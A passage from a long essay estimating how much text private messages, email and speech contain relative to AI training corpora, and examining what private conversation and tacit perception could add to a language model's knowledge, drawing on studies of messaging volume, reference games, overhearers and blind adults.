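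Models struggle with inference as well as with seeing. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models on tasks that call for quick visual judgement. Perception accounted for 53 per cent and abstract reasoning for only 5. Another 41 per cent were failures to infer something that the picture doesn't show directly, such as what a person intends or how many objects are out of sight. People make such inferences from ordinary knowledge of how things and people behave, and they rarely have reason to explain them in a caption.

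Several models in the Google exam answered incorrectly when asked how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them. To answer correctly, a model has to combine position, number and absence, three of the four things that Kamath and colleagues found caption writers leave out. That makes their explanation plausible for current models too, but it remains untested. Finding out whether the captions are to blame would require training a large model from the start on captions that include these things, which the researchers couldn't afford to do.

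## How much larger is private conversation than the text models are trained on?

Stored private messages probably contain about forty times as much text as Meta used to train its Llama 3 model in 2024. That is about as much text as all the web pages that search engines index, but fewer words than people worldwide speak in a week. These are rough estimates of volume, and they don't show whether the messages would teach a model anything new.

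### How many words are in everyone's messages?

Messaging companies occasionally announce how many messages they carry, but rarely how long the messages are or how many they keep. In 2024, the blog Educating Silicon combined such announcements with some guesses to estimate the total:

stored words = messages sent per day × words per message × share stored × days kept.

Meta, which owns WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, had reported more than 140 billion messages a day in 2023. Less reliable figures for WeChat, Apple's iMessage and Snapchat brought the total to about 200 billion. The blogger found it hard to believe that Meta's 3.5 billion users each sent an average of 40 messages a day, and so assumed that the figures were for messages received, which count a group message once for each recipient. The blogger therefore halved the total to 100 billion messages sent.

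The other inputs were an average of 5.85 words per message, from a study of WhatsApp, and guesses that companies store three-quarters of all messages and hold about three years' worth. This gives

100 billion × 5.85 × 0.75 × 1,095 ≈ 480 trillion words.

At three-quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 650 trillion tokens.

Email adds about 900 trillion words, or 1,200 trillion tokens, over five years, according to an estimate on the blog Educating Silicon. Educating Silicon started from about 350 billion emails a day and removed spam and extra copies, which left 11 billion distinct messages of 50 words each. The result depends heavily on the share of spam, which published estimates put anywhere from 50 to 85 per cent. The blog used 85 per cent, and using 50 per cent would more than triple the total.

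Researchers at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, made a separate estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024). They started with the 100 billion messages a day that Meta's apps handled in 2020, and calculated that these apps produce 165 trillion tokens a year and hold more than a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) in total. Their total is larger than the blog's mainly because it covers a longer period. A quadrillion tokens takes about six years to build up at that rate, and they made no deduction for deleted messages.

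They also seem to have converted words to tokens by multiplying by 0.8 instead of dividing. By their own rule that a token is about 0.8 of a word, an average message of 5.66 words is about 7 tokens, not about 4.5. Correcting this raises the yearly figure to about 260 trillion tokens, so four years of messages would reach a quadrillion.

Their email figure of 625 trillion tokens is also easy to misread. It covers only one year of email, but they compare it with the total stock of text on closed websites. Five years at that rate would come to about 3,100 trillion tokens, more than twice the blog's estimate.

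### The weakest numbers

*A Study of WhatsApp Usage Patterns and Prediction Models without Message Content* (Rosenfeld, Sina and colleagues, 2018) has data for checking both the length of a message and the ratio of messages sent to messages received. It uses records of 6.4 million messages, copied with permission from the phones of 111 students aged 18 to 34. The records include the number of words in each message but not the words themselves.

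These students sent an average of 38 messages a day, so the 40 that seemed too high to the blogger is possible, at least for young people who use WhatsApp a lot. Those under 25 sent 45 a day and older students sent 30, which suggests that the average for all ages is lower. If Meta's figure meant messages sent, there was no need to halve the total, and the stored messages come to nearly 1,300 trillion tokens. If it meant messages received, halving may not have reduced the total enough. The students received 107 messages a day, nearly three for each one they sent, and applying that ratio would reduce the estimate to about 460 trillion.

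Public statements don't make clear which meaning is right. In 2020, NDTV reported that WhatsApp "delivered" roughly 100 billion messages a day, while Fortune (2020) wrote that the service was "exchanging" them.

The figure for message length is also weak. Rosenfeld and colleagues found an average of 5.66 words, close to the blog's figure, but they recruited their students mainly on campus in Israel. If most of them wrote in Hebrew, which attaches words such as "and" and "the" to the next word, the same messages would contain more words in English. Other studies have found longer messages. *What Happens After You Both Swipe Right* (2016) reported an average of 11.4 words on a dating app. *WhatsApp, Doc?* (2018) reported a median of 136 characters, perhaps two dozen words, for text messages in public WhatsApp groups, though 39 per cent of messages there contained links. The dating app is the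 better comparison, because people probably write differently in public groups than in private, and its average would nearly double the estimate.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much they store. The students' phones held about 15 months of messages on average, less than half the three years the blogger assumed. But a company's servers may keep messages that a user has deleted from a phone.

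Together, the less generous assumptions (fewer messages sent, 5.66 words each and 15 months of history) give about 190 trillion tokens, and the more generous ones (200 billion messages sent, 11.4 words each and three years of history) give about 2,500 trillion. The estimate of 650 trillion could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

Message volumes have probably grown since these estimates. According to veb.it's *WhatsApp, quanti messaggi si inviano ogni giorno* (2026), WhatsApp carried about 30 billion messages a day in 2015 and 65 billion in 2018, and the last official figure, from October 2020, was 100 billion. Industry estimates for 2024 and 2025 range from 140 to 150 billion. These are plausible, because WhatsApp had about two billion users in 2020, who sent about 50 messages a day each, and now has more than three billion, as Prokerala's *WhatsApp's big plan* (2026)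 reports. At the same rate, three billion users would send 150 billion messages a day. If all the apps had grown by half, three years of messages at the new rate would come to nearly 1,000 trillion tokens.

Meta's latest figure is for a single moment, so it can't show how much larger private conversation is than the text models are trained on. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said WhatsApp peaked at 30 million messages per second during the World Cup final. An average of 150 billion messages a day is about 1.7 million per second, so the peak was many times the normal rate.

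All these estimates leave out voice notes. WhatsApp users send about seven billion of them a day, according to The Outlier (2024). If the average note lasted half a minute and people spoke 140 words a minute, these notes would contain nearly 500 billion words a day, compared with the 585 billion that Educating Silicon estimated for all typed messages.

### Compared with what?

Private messages look largest beside the training corpus of a single model. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the stored messages would contain about 43 times as much text. Corpora have grown since then. Epoch AI lists 30 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 4 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3, both from April 2025. It also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only 23 trillion for a smaller model released alongside it, so the larger figure is doubtful. Not every new model uses a bigger corpus.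 *Motif 3* (2026) reports training on about 12.5 trillion tokens, but some of its tokens contain several words, so this is equivalent to more than 15 trillion by other ways of dividing text. The makers of many leading commercial models don't disclose the size of their corpora.

The web is much larger than any of these corpora. Villalobos and colleagues estimated how many pages Google indexes by comparing the number of results it reported for each of 100 words with how often those words occur in a large sample of web text. They arrived at about 250 billion pages. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their median estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, was 510 trillion. They also used the amount of text people upload each year to estimate the size of the whole web, including pages that search engines can't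 reach, such as most Facebook posts.

The table compares these amounts with the 650 trillion tokens of stored messages. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Body of text | Trillions of tokens | Size of stored messages in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3's training corpus (2024) | 15 | 43 times as large |
| Qwen3's training corpus (2025) | 36 | 18 times as large |
| Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | 130 (100–260) | 5 times as large |
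| Web pages that search engines index | 510 (130–2,100) | 1.3 times as large |
| Stored email | 1,200 | About half as large |
| The whole web | 3,100 (1,900–5,200) | About a fifth as large |

Even the low estimate for private messages, 190 trillion tokens, is five times the size of Qwen3's corpus. Even the high estimate, 2,500 trillion, is smaller than the central estimate for the whole web. The comparison with indexed pages is much less certain. If private messages total 650 trillion tokens, as the blog estimates, they could be anywhere from less than a third the size of the indexed web to five times its size.

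Training corpora are much smaller than the web partly because developers discard most of what they collect. Villalobos and colleagues think that only 10 to 40 per cent of web text is worth using once duplicates are removed, but that models can benefit from training on it several times. After adjusting for both, they put the usable public stock at about 300 trillion tokens in their 2024 summary, with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Comparing this with 650 trillion tokens of unfiltered messages would be unfair, because many private messages are "ok", "on my way" or "happy birthday", and a developer who filtered them as strictly as web pages would discard a large share.

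Duplicates also complicate the comparison with training corpora. FineWeb, a public collection of English web pages, contains 15 trillion tokens, but Educating Silicon reports that only three or four trillion would remain if its makers removed every duplicate. They kept many because models trained on the fully deduplicated version did worse. The private messages would contain around 200 times as much text as that version if none of them repeated each other, but many do.

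*No, AI hasn't run out of data*, from OpenMined, a non-profit that promotes ways of using private data without exposing it, estimates that AI has used less than 0.01 per cent of all data. The rest comes to more than 180 zettabytes, but that includes video, images and machine records as well as writing. At four bytes per token, the text of the whole web would equal only about one part in fifteen million of that amount. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the estimate about how much private conversation there is.

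### Why so much text would last such a short time

Villalobos and colleagues calculated that using private text would postpone a shortage of training data by only about a year and a half. They estimated that closed social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Adding both to a similarly generous estimate for the indexed web would triple the supply. Messages alone would delay the shortage by less than a year.

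The delay is short because training corpora had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If the supply grows by a factor of k and demand grows by a factor of g each year, the extra supply lasts

ln k / ln g years.

For k = 3 and g = 2.4, that is about 1.25 years. The paper's figure is slightly longer, probably because its full projection includes limits on computing power, which slow the growth in demand. Epoch AI has since estimated that corpora grow 3.7-fold a year, which would cut the delay to about ten months. Demand growing that fast would soon use up any fixed supply, so the short delay doesn't show that people write little in private. It also doesn't measure what a model could learn from messages about subjects that public text neglects.

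Developers are unlikely to get all this text. Villalobos and colleagues call training on it a grave violation of users' privacy and expect legal challenges. They also note that competing companies hold different parts of it, so no single developer could use it all.

### A week of talk

People say far more than they type. Educating Silicon estimates that people speak about 115 trillion words, or 150 trillion tokens, every day, assuming that nine-tenths of the world's 8.1 billion people are old enough to talk and that each says 16,000 words a day. All stored private messages would amount to about four days of this talk, and stored emails to another eight. Llama 3's training corpus, at around 11 trillion words, equals a little over two hours.

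According to the blog's figures, people type about one word in private for every hundred they say aloud. The blog describes this as about 1 per cent of speech being recorded, mostly as emails and instant messages, but people type those, so the figure can't be a share of speech. The share of speech that anyone records must be far smaller, and most recordings are of broadcasts, videos and meetings rather than private conversations at home.

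The figure of 16,000 words a day matches the best-known measurement. In *Are Women Really More Talkative Than Men?* (2007), Matthias Mehl and colleagues gave 396 university students in the United States and Mexico a recorder that switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes. From these samples, they estimated that women spoke 16,215 words a day and men 15,669, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

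A much larger study produced lower figures. In 2025, Colin Tidwell, Mehl and colleagues combined recordings of 2,197 people from 22 samples in four countries, and estimated that women speak 13,349 words a day and men 11,950. Individuals ranged from fewer than a hundred words a day to more than 120,000. At an average of about 12,700 words, the world total falls to roughly 93 trillion words a day, and the stored messages equal about five days of talk instead of four. Even this study covered only four countries, so nobody knows how much people talk in most of the world. But for the stored messages to equal even a month of talk, the average person would have to say only about 2,200 words a day.

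The blog Educating Silicon estimates that people speak 1.9 trillion words a day by phone, more than three times the number they type in messages. WhatsApp calls may add about two trillion more at a normal speaking rate, based on Fortune's report that users spent 15 billion minutes on them, apparently per day, at a peak in April 2020. Almost nobody except intelligence agencies keeps recordings of calls. Educating Silicon mentions an American programme that from 2011 stored a month of calls at a time for entire countries, including the Bahamas.

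Almost all past speech is lost. By the same blog's estimate, people have spoken about three million trillion words since 1800, more than 250,000 times as many as Llama 3 was trained on.

### Languages with little writing

Worldwide totals combine languages with very different amounts of public text. English has trillions of tokens, but *Arkios* (2026) describes an English–Nepali language model whose developers could find only about 4.18 billion tokens of public Nepali from all sources, so they had to train it on the same Nepali text repeatedly. They expected that making the model larger without finding more text would improve its English much more than its Nepali.

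Nepali is an official language with newspapers, schools and a long literature, and about 13 million people in Nepal speak it as their first language. If each of them says 12,700 words a day, together they speak as many words in about 40 minutes as that whole corpus contains. If they sent private messages at the world's average rate, they would type that many words in less than five days, though some of the messages would be in English or in Nepali spelled with Roman letters. Three years of stored messages would be well over a hundred times the size of the public corpus, whereas the world's messages are about as large as the indexed web. The claim that private messaging is much larger than public text is therefore much stronger for Nepali than for the world overall.

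Many languages have much less writing than Nepali, or none. Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, lists about 7,000 living languages and has evidence of a writing system for only around 4,000. Even where a writing system exists, speakers may hardly use it. If they type in a national language and use their own only for speech, their private messages would add little text in their own language.

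Most of these languages have few speakers, so they add little to the total volume of speech, but some of what their speakers know may exist in no other language. In *Language extinction triggers the loss of unique medicinal knowledge* (2021), Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte examined 12,495 medicinal uses of plants among speakers of 236 Indigenous languages in North America, north-west Amazonia and New Guinea. More than 75 per cent of the uses appeared in only one language.

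That percentage may be too high, because a use can seem unique if nobody asked the neighbouring communities about it. The study also can't show how much knowledge remains unwritten, since Cámara-Leret and Bascompte drew on uses that other researchers had already published. A language model could have been trained on botanical papers that describe many of them. The study does suggest that knowledge of plants is unevenly spread, so a corpus could lack an entire community's herbal medicine while missing only a tiny share of the world's words.

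### Conversations with chatbots

AI companies now directly receive one kind of private conversation, the kind people have with AI products. By mid-2025, ChatGPT's more than 700 million weekly users were sending about 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to OpenMined. That is one prompt for every 40 private messages in Educating Silicon's estimate, but prompts can be much longer. Even at an average of 20 words, they would come to about 24 trillion tokens a year, as much as the training corpus of some models from 2025. Users paste in some of this text from elsewhere, so the amount of new writing is smaller.

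Chatbots also add to the volume of recorded conversation. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models generated 100 billion words a day in 2024. But only the users' messages can contain new information about people's lives, such as the fact that someone's shoelace broke.

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all trained models on some of their consumers' chats. OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out. Anthropic had previously not trained on most consumer chats, but that August it began asking Claude users to choose, with permission on by default. Google used Gemini conversations if the user's activity setting was on, which was the default for adults. All three excluded paying business customers' data by default.

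Meta said in 2025 that it did not train its AI on private messages with friends and family unless someone in the chat shared them with the AI, and Google said that it did not use the contents of Gmail to train Gemini. An AI product may still use private text that its maker doesn't train on. For example, OpenMined describes a feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a company's Slack messages and Google Drive files to answer questions. The model can use that text for the task, but it doesn't learn from it unless the developer also trains on it.

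Some conversations with chatbots may also stay out of training corpora. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta launched an incognito mode for its AI assistant, on WhatsApp and in a separate app, and said that even the company could not see conversations in this mode.

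## What would private conversation tell a model that public text does not?

Private conversation would mostly add particular facts, such as which delivery van has room on Thursday or what a manager really thinks of the plan she praised in a meeting. It would probably add much less general knowledge. An outsider would misunderstand some of it, because people who know each other well leave a lot out.

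The amount of private text doesn't settle how much it would add. Let W be the state of the world, T all public text and P all private conversation. The information that T and P together hold about the world splits into two parts:

I(W; T, P) = I(W; T) + I(W; P | T).

The last term is the information private conversation would add for someone who had already learned everything in the public text. A billion "happy birthday" messages add almost nothing to it, while one message mentioning that the back gate at number 14 doesn't lock adds a little, if nobody has published that fact. Nobody can calculate this term for real text, but there is evidence about which kinds of fact would contribute to it.

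### What only people on the spot know

The economist Friedrich Hayek described one such kind of fact in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), while arguing about whether a central authority or many separate people should plan an economy. He accepted that a group of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but he thought almost everyone else had an advantage in "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One person knows that a machine is standing idle, and another knows of spare stock that could help when supplies stop. A shipper makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail empty or half full.

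Hayek argued that this knowledge can't reach a planner as statistics, because statisticians have to group together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for the decision. Private messages can preserve those differences. When a dispatcher texts a colleague that the Leeds van has room on Thursday, the message records the van, the place and the day. A model trained on that message months later could not use it to fill the van, but it might learn from thousands of such messages how often vans run half empty and what dispatchers do about it.

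Some local knowledge also reaches public text through prices. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has gone. The price rises in both cases, and people use less tin without needing to know why. A published price is a trace of facts that most people never hear about, much as the implicit-world hypothesis would predict. But both causes can produce the same price, so a reader can't tell from the price alone which one occurred.

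### A message to Priya

Ankit Maloo gives a workplace example in *Experts Have World Models. LLMs Have Word Models*, an essay Latent Space published in February 2026. Someone three weeks into a new job asks ChatGPT to draft a message requesting that Priya, the overworked lead designer, review some mock-ups. The draft is polite and says there is no rush. A friend who works in finance thinks it is perfect.

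A colleague who has been at the company for three years advises against sending the draft. Priya deals with urgent messages first, so she will get to fifteen others with deadlines before this one. She also can't tell from the draft whether the review will take ten minutes or two hours. The colleague suggests asking her for fifteen minutes before Friday and explaining which part of the design is holding up the work.

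Maloo argues that models lack this kind of knowledge because it lies "in outcomes that were never written down". The example is invented, and some of the colleague's advice is common in published guides to writing email. A newcomer couldn't learn from a guide how Priya herself reacts, but the company's message archive might show it. The archive records when each request reached her and when she replied, so a learner could compare how quickly she answered requests with and without deadlines. It would be less reliable evidence of her reasons, since she may have been ill or answered in the corridor.

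Maloo makes a similar point about investors. When they publish an argument for buying something, they leave out how much they have staked on it and what they would do if they were wrong. Their messages to business partners may well include both, so private text could fill part of the gap he describes.

### What people hide, and what they chat about

Some public text misleads because people misstate their opinions under perceived social pressure, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used the idea to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe seemed secure until shortly before they fell in 1989. Many of their opponents had kept quiet, so each thought opposition was rarer than it was.

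In a survey of about 2,500 Americans, published in 2017, Katherine Coffman, Lucas Coffman and Keith Marzilli Ericson measured how much people conceal. One group answered sensitive questions directly on an anonymous online form. The other group saw lists of statements that each included a sensitive one, and reported only how many were true of them. A total of three doesn't reveal which three statements a person counted. To estimate how many people counted the sensitive statement, the researchers took the group's average total and subtracted the average for the same list without that statement.

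The second method produced 65 per cent more reports of not being heterosexual and 67 per cent more disapproval of having an openly gay manager, so people had been hiding both a minority identity and prejudice against it. As with the green bananas, more of the same public text wouldn't correct the distortion.

Private conversation would reveal some of what public text leaves out, since people tell friends things they wouldn't publish. But they also hide things from friends and relatives. The people in the survey concealed their views even on a form that no acquaintance would see, so many of them probably aren't frank with people they know either. Public text also includes anonymous forums and the results of surveys like this one, so a model could learn from it that people hide such opinions and roughly how often.

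Most everyday talk is about people. In the 1990s, Robin Dunbar and colleagues listened to conversations in relaxed settings such as university cafeterias and found that social topics took up about two-thirds of the time. Megan Robbins and Alexander Karan (2020) studied recordings of 467 people from the same kind of intermittent recorder that Mehl used to count words. They defined gossip as talk about someone who isn't there, and estimated that people spend 52 minutes a day on it. About three-quarters of it was neutral, neither praising nor criticising the person.

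A model can learn from novels and newspapers that people discuss divorces and new jobs, but it would need private conversations to learn whose marriage is in trouble on a particular street. Most facts like that matter to only a few people, though together they take up a large part of human conversation.

Private messages might also give a better idea of how common ordinary events are. News sites report plane crashes, while passengers text their families that they have landed. A parent tells a grandparent that the baby slept well. People send such messages because one particular reader wants to know, so the messages may reduce reporting bias for such events. But people don't text each other that they are breathing, and they probably still text "running late" more often than "on time".

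### The ice skater

People can say less to each other when they have more shared background, which makes private conversation harder for outsiders to use. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, measured this with eight pairs of Stanford students. The students in each pair sat on either side of a screen, each with the same 12 cards showing abstract figures made of simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put hers in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time, and the matchers misplaced only 2 per cent of the cards.

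In the first round, one director described a figure as looking like someone ice skating, but with two arms stuck out in front. By the fourth round he was calling it "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and the number of times they spoke about each figure fell from 3.7 to about one. A simple description from the director and an "okay" from the matcher were enough for 18 per cent of figures in the first round and 84 per cent in the sixth.

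The task required as much information in the last round as in the first. There are 12! ways to arrange 12 cards, so specifying one takes log₂(12!) bits, or about 29. Directors used roughly 490 words to do this in the first round and fewer than 100 in the sixth. They could leave out about 400 words because the matcher remembered the earlier rounds.

Directors also used fewer words as each round went on, though this drop was smaller than the one across rounds. Fewer cards remained, so each new figure was easier to pick out. In the first round, directors used 4.6 fewer words with each position, but in the sixth only 0.4 fewer. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs take this shrinking difference as evidence that the pairs had settled on names, which stayed much the same however many cards were left.

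Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs contrast conversation with what they call a literary model of reference, in which people choose their words as though writing for distant readers who can't reply. Most public text has to be written this way. A language model is also a distant reader, so public text is in one respect better suited to it than private messages are. But Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also point out that many people, and even whole societies, use language only in conversation. Public text can describe these people, but it contains little in their own words.

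When speakers get a new listener, they drop their shorthand and go back to longer descriptions, which they gradually shorten again, according to *From partners to populations* (2021). This should make private archives easier for outsiders to understand. People probably explain more when a new colleague starts work or a cousin joins the family group chat, and a model could use those explanations to interpret other messages.

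### Listening in

A model trained on private logs is an overhearer. It receives the words, but they weren't addressed to it and it couldn't ask what they meant. In 1989, Michael Schober and Herbert Clark tested human overhearers on conversations from the same kind of figure game. The overhearers did worse than the matchers who had taken part. Those who heard the whole game did better than those who started listening in the third round, after the pair had agreed on names for many of the figures.

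Memory doesn't fully explain the difference, because even people who heard every word from the start did worse than the matchers. In a conversation, the speaker keeps explaining until the addressee understands. If the addressee recognises a figure after half a sentence, the speaker moves on, and an overhearer who needed the rest never hears it.

More recent experiments show that outsiders can still work out a good deal. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (2025), Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues used chat transcripts from an online version of the game, played by groups of two to six people. Sixty outsiders each read 60 short transcripts in a mixed order and chose which of the 12 figures the players were discussing. They were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 8.3 per cent for guessing, but did worse than the original players.

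They found descriptions from the last round slightly harder than those from the first, though the difference was clear only in a second experiment. Descriptions that resembled the ones other groups had used were much easier. The groups' shorthand therefore usually kept some connection to ordinary meanings, as "the ice skater" does. The picture-and-caption model CLIP chose the right figure 31 per cent of the time, and 55 per cent with an add-on program trained on other descriptions from these games.

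A score of 62 per cent is probably higher than an outsider would get with real private messages, because these readers could see all 12 possible answers. Someone reading a family's messages has no list of what "the usual problem" might mean. Garfinkel's couple knew about the broken shoelace, but an outsider would not know that a shoelace was a possibility.

In *It Couldn't Help But Overhear*, Madureira and Schlangen (2024) argue that models trained on recorded dialogue learn to continue conversations they had no part in. They ran a small pilot with a game in which one player describes a scene and another rebuilds it from clip art. Three people read the conversation up to each of 90 points and decided whether they would ask for clarification. The original player had asked at half of those points.

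The readers' average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.51 out of 1. Tossing a coin would score about 0.5, since half the cases were positive. One reader asked for clarification 36 per cent of the time and another 85 per cent, and the three readers barely agreed with one another. A log therefore records what one person did where others would have acted differently, and is only limited evidence of what that person had understood.

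This is a reason to doubt that a model can learn from logs exactly when a person would ask a question. It is much weaker evidence that a model can't learn facts from them, because the model can still learn from the answer once someone has asked. Madureira and Schlangen themselves cite experiments by Jean Fox Tree in which overhearers understood instructions more easily from a dialogue than from a monologue. They also note that written dialogue is easier to follow than speech, because readers can go back over difficult parts.

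### What a long history gives back

A single exchange can be misleading even when the surrounding archive explains it. In *The machine wasn't in the room when we voted on "bullshit"* (2026), a blogger recalls that a team leader posted a photo of him giving a talk, and a colleague reacted with a pile-of-poo emoji. He thinks a language model given only the photo and the emoji would confidently read the reaction as mild ridicule. It was an affectionate reference to his slide that said "Cut the bullshit". He had asked his colleagues beforehand whether he could use the word, and all four who replied had said yes.

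He doesn't report testing a model on this. His example also supports the opposite case, because his question, the photo and the emoji were all on Slack. A model with the wider archive, including the earlier discussion, could have worked out the joke.

Short samples seem to reveal much less to an outsider about what a speaker knows. In *Assessing Common Ground through Language-based Cultural Consensus*, Domanski, Rudinger and colleagues recorded museum visitors explaining what sports are for 30 to 60 seconds. Some visitors considered themselves experts on sport and others novices. Outsiders then read transcripts from one expert and one novice, and judged which one a third speaker resembled. Guessing would be right half the time. People were right 54 per cent of the time, GPT-4 58 per cent and the older GPT-3.5 50 per cent. Newer models may do better.

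The best evidence for the value of a long history comes from Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*. They tested four models that handle both pictures and text, giving each a description from the figure game and different amounts of earlier conversation. The table shows the approximate probability the models gave to the correct figure.

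| Earlier conversation the model received | Probability of the correct figure |
|---|---|
| None | Slightly above 8% (chance) |
| From other groups | 30–50% |
| From the same group | Up to about 80% |

The other groups' conversations gave the models practice at the game, so the further improvement came from learning what this group called the figures. The models also did poorly when the researchers kept the group's conversation about the other eleven figures but removed every earlier exchange about the figure in question.

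People may carry over more from one case to another than Tan's models did. *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025) studied 151 pairs, who described some figures separately, then played the game with different ones. Conventions that formed during the game carried over to the figures the pair had never discussed. The two results aren't directly comparable, because these people produced their own descriptions, while Tan's models only interpreted someone else's. But the study suggests a pair's history contains clues to how they will describe new things.

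Tan and colleagues gave the models an important advantage by showing them the correct figure after each earlier description. Private archives only sometimes identify the object being discussed, for example when someone sends a photo of it. More often, the people talking can see or remember the object, and the text doesn't identify it. The 80 per cent therefore shows what a history can contribute when it connects words to things, and a history of words alone would probably contribute less.

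The order and grouping of messages matter too. In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls language models "agent smoothies" because they blend text from millions of writers with different perspectives and background knowledge. A developer who split a couple's messages into separate training examples would lose much of what makes them understandable. If they stayed together in order, a model could interpret each message using both earlier messages and later ones, which the couple didn't have at the time.

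### Evidence from keyboards and email

Phone keyboards that suggest the next word provide some direct evidence, because companies have trained their models on what people type in private. *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction* (2018), by Andrew Hard and colleagues at Google, describes one such model. In federated learning, each phone adjusts a copy of the model using its owner's typing and sends back only the adjustments, which the company averages. Google's federated model predicted words slightly better than one trained on the company's servers.

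Both models in this experiment learned from phone typing, so it did not compare private text with public text. The model on the servers learned from snippets that users had agreed to share. Typing from a broader set of phones was slightly more useful than those snippets for predicting what people type on phones.

In *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-Device Applications* (2024), Shanshan Wu, Zheng Xu and colleagues at Google came closer to comparing private conversation with public text. They used a large model trained on public text to select, rewrite and invent passages that resembled phone messages, then trained small keyboard models on the results. On real users' phones, these models' next-word accuracy was 19 to 23 per cent higher than that of models trained on ordinary web text. The gain is relative, so a model that had been right 10 times in 100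 would now be right about 12 times.

Private typing must therefore differ noticeably from ordinary web text. But a model trained on public text could already imitate private typing well enough to make up part of the difference. It could write a convincing message about a late bus, but it could not supply the fact that a particular bus was late last Tuesday.

Next-word accuracy is also a poor measure of knowledge about the world. A keyboard can suggest "way" after "on my" without any information about where the person is going. The 2018 model had only about 1.4 million parameters, far too few to store many facts about its users' lives, so even a large improvement would have been weak evidence of what a big model could learn from the same text.

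Some language models have already learned from private email. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, American regulators released about half a million messages from the accounts of roughly 150 employees, most of them senior managers. The Pile, a public training collection released in 2020, included these messages to help models learn how people write email. They would be a poor test of whether private email teaches models facts missing from public text, because investigators and journalists have written so much about the company.

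### How much would it add?

The evidence suggests that private text would add far more information about individuals than about the world as a whole. A model trained on Dana's parents' messages might learn a lot about Dana's shoes but very little about shoes in general. The Strong form of the hypothesis needs such facts, but the Moderate form does not need most of them.

Private text could add general knowledge where a whole group talks about something but hardly anyone publishes it. Examples might include trade methods that workers learn from one another on the job, or medicinal plants known to speakers of a language with little writing. Another likely example is opinions that people hide in public but share with each other.

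The overhearing experiments are a reason to lower the estimated value of all this text, but not to zero. Outsiders understood well over half of the descriptions in Boyce's experiment, and models did much better when they had a group's own history. A developer would probably learn more from a few thousand complete archives that included photos and explanations to newcomers than from the same number of messages picked at random from millions of people.

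Researchers could measure the effect directly by training two models of the same size on the same amount of text, replacing some of the public text with private conversations for one of them. They could then test both on general facts and, separately, on facts about the people in the conversations. The experiment is hard to justify, because a model that can answer questions about those people can reveal their private lives to strangers. Even if one person in a conversation agreed to share it, the others might not have. The blogger with the emoji objects that workplace conversations are already going into AI systems and "nobody is asking me first".

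## How much of perception and practical skill gets into words?

A good deal of perception gets into words, especially how colours, notes and animals compare with one another, but much less practical skill does. Even a recording of every conversation on Earth would contain little about how a jar lid feels just before it loosens. People seldom describe that feeling while opening jars, and might not be able to if asked. Tacit knowledge is the usual name for knowledge that people use but do not, or cannot, put into words.

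Research on how much of perception gets into words has mostly studied language models and people blind from birth, who learn about colour almost entirely from what others say. Blind people have a large advantage over a text-only model, because they have touched fur and feathers and can hear roughly how big a dog is.

### What people born blind know about appearance

The philosopher John Locke doubted that any explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He thought a blind person might learn to call marigolds yellow and suppose that the word described their texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people. Each participant sorted cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers compared how often each group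 put each pair of animals in the same pile. They also scored how easy the piles were to describe, giving higher scores when sighted people used few words and agreed on them.

| Sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that flamingos are birds can infer that they have feathers, but not that they are pink. If blind people instead learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, they should know most about colour, which is much the easiest feature to describe. Yet blind and sighted participants agreed least about colour.

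The mistakes fit this explanation. Half the blind participants thought hippos had fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot and most blind people the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. Sharks have scales that are too fine to see easily, and about 55 per cent of blind participants said they have scales, as fish generally do, while 75 per cent of sighted participants said they have skin.

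Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, objected that people may not mention a colour even when it is easy to describe. They searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for the colours of the same 30 animals. Only 25 per cent of the mentions gave the typical colour, and for 23 of the animals the most frequent colour word was untypical, as in "white elephant". A blind person who learned from such talk would be as badly informed about the colour of elephants as the small language models were about the colour of bananas. On this account, reporting bias explains the low agreement on colour, and blind people may still be learning from descriptions.

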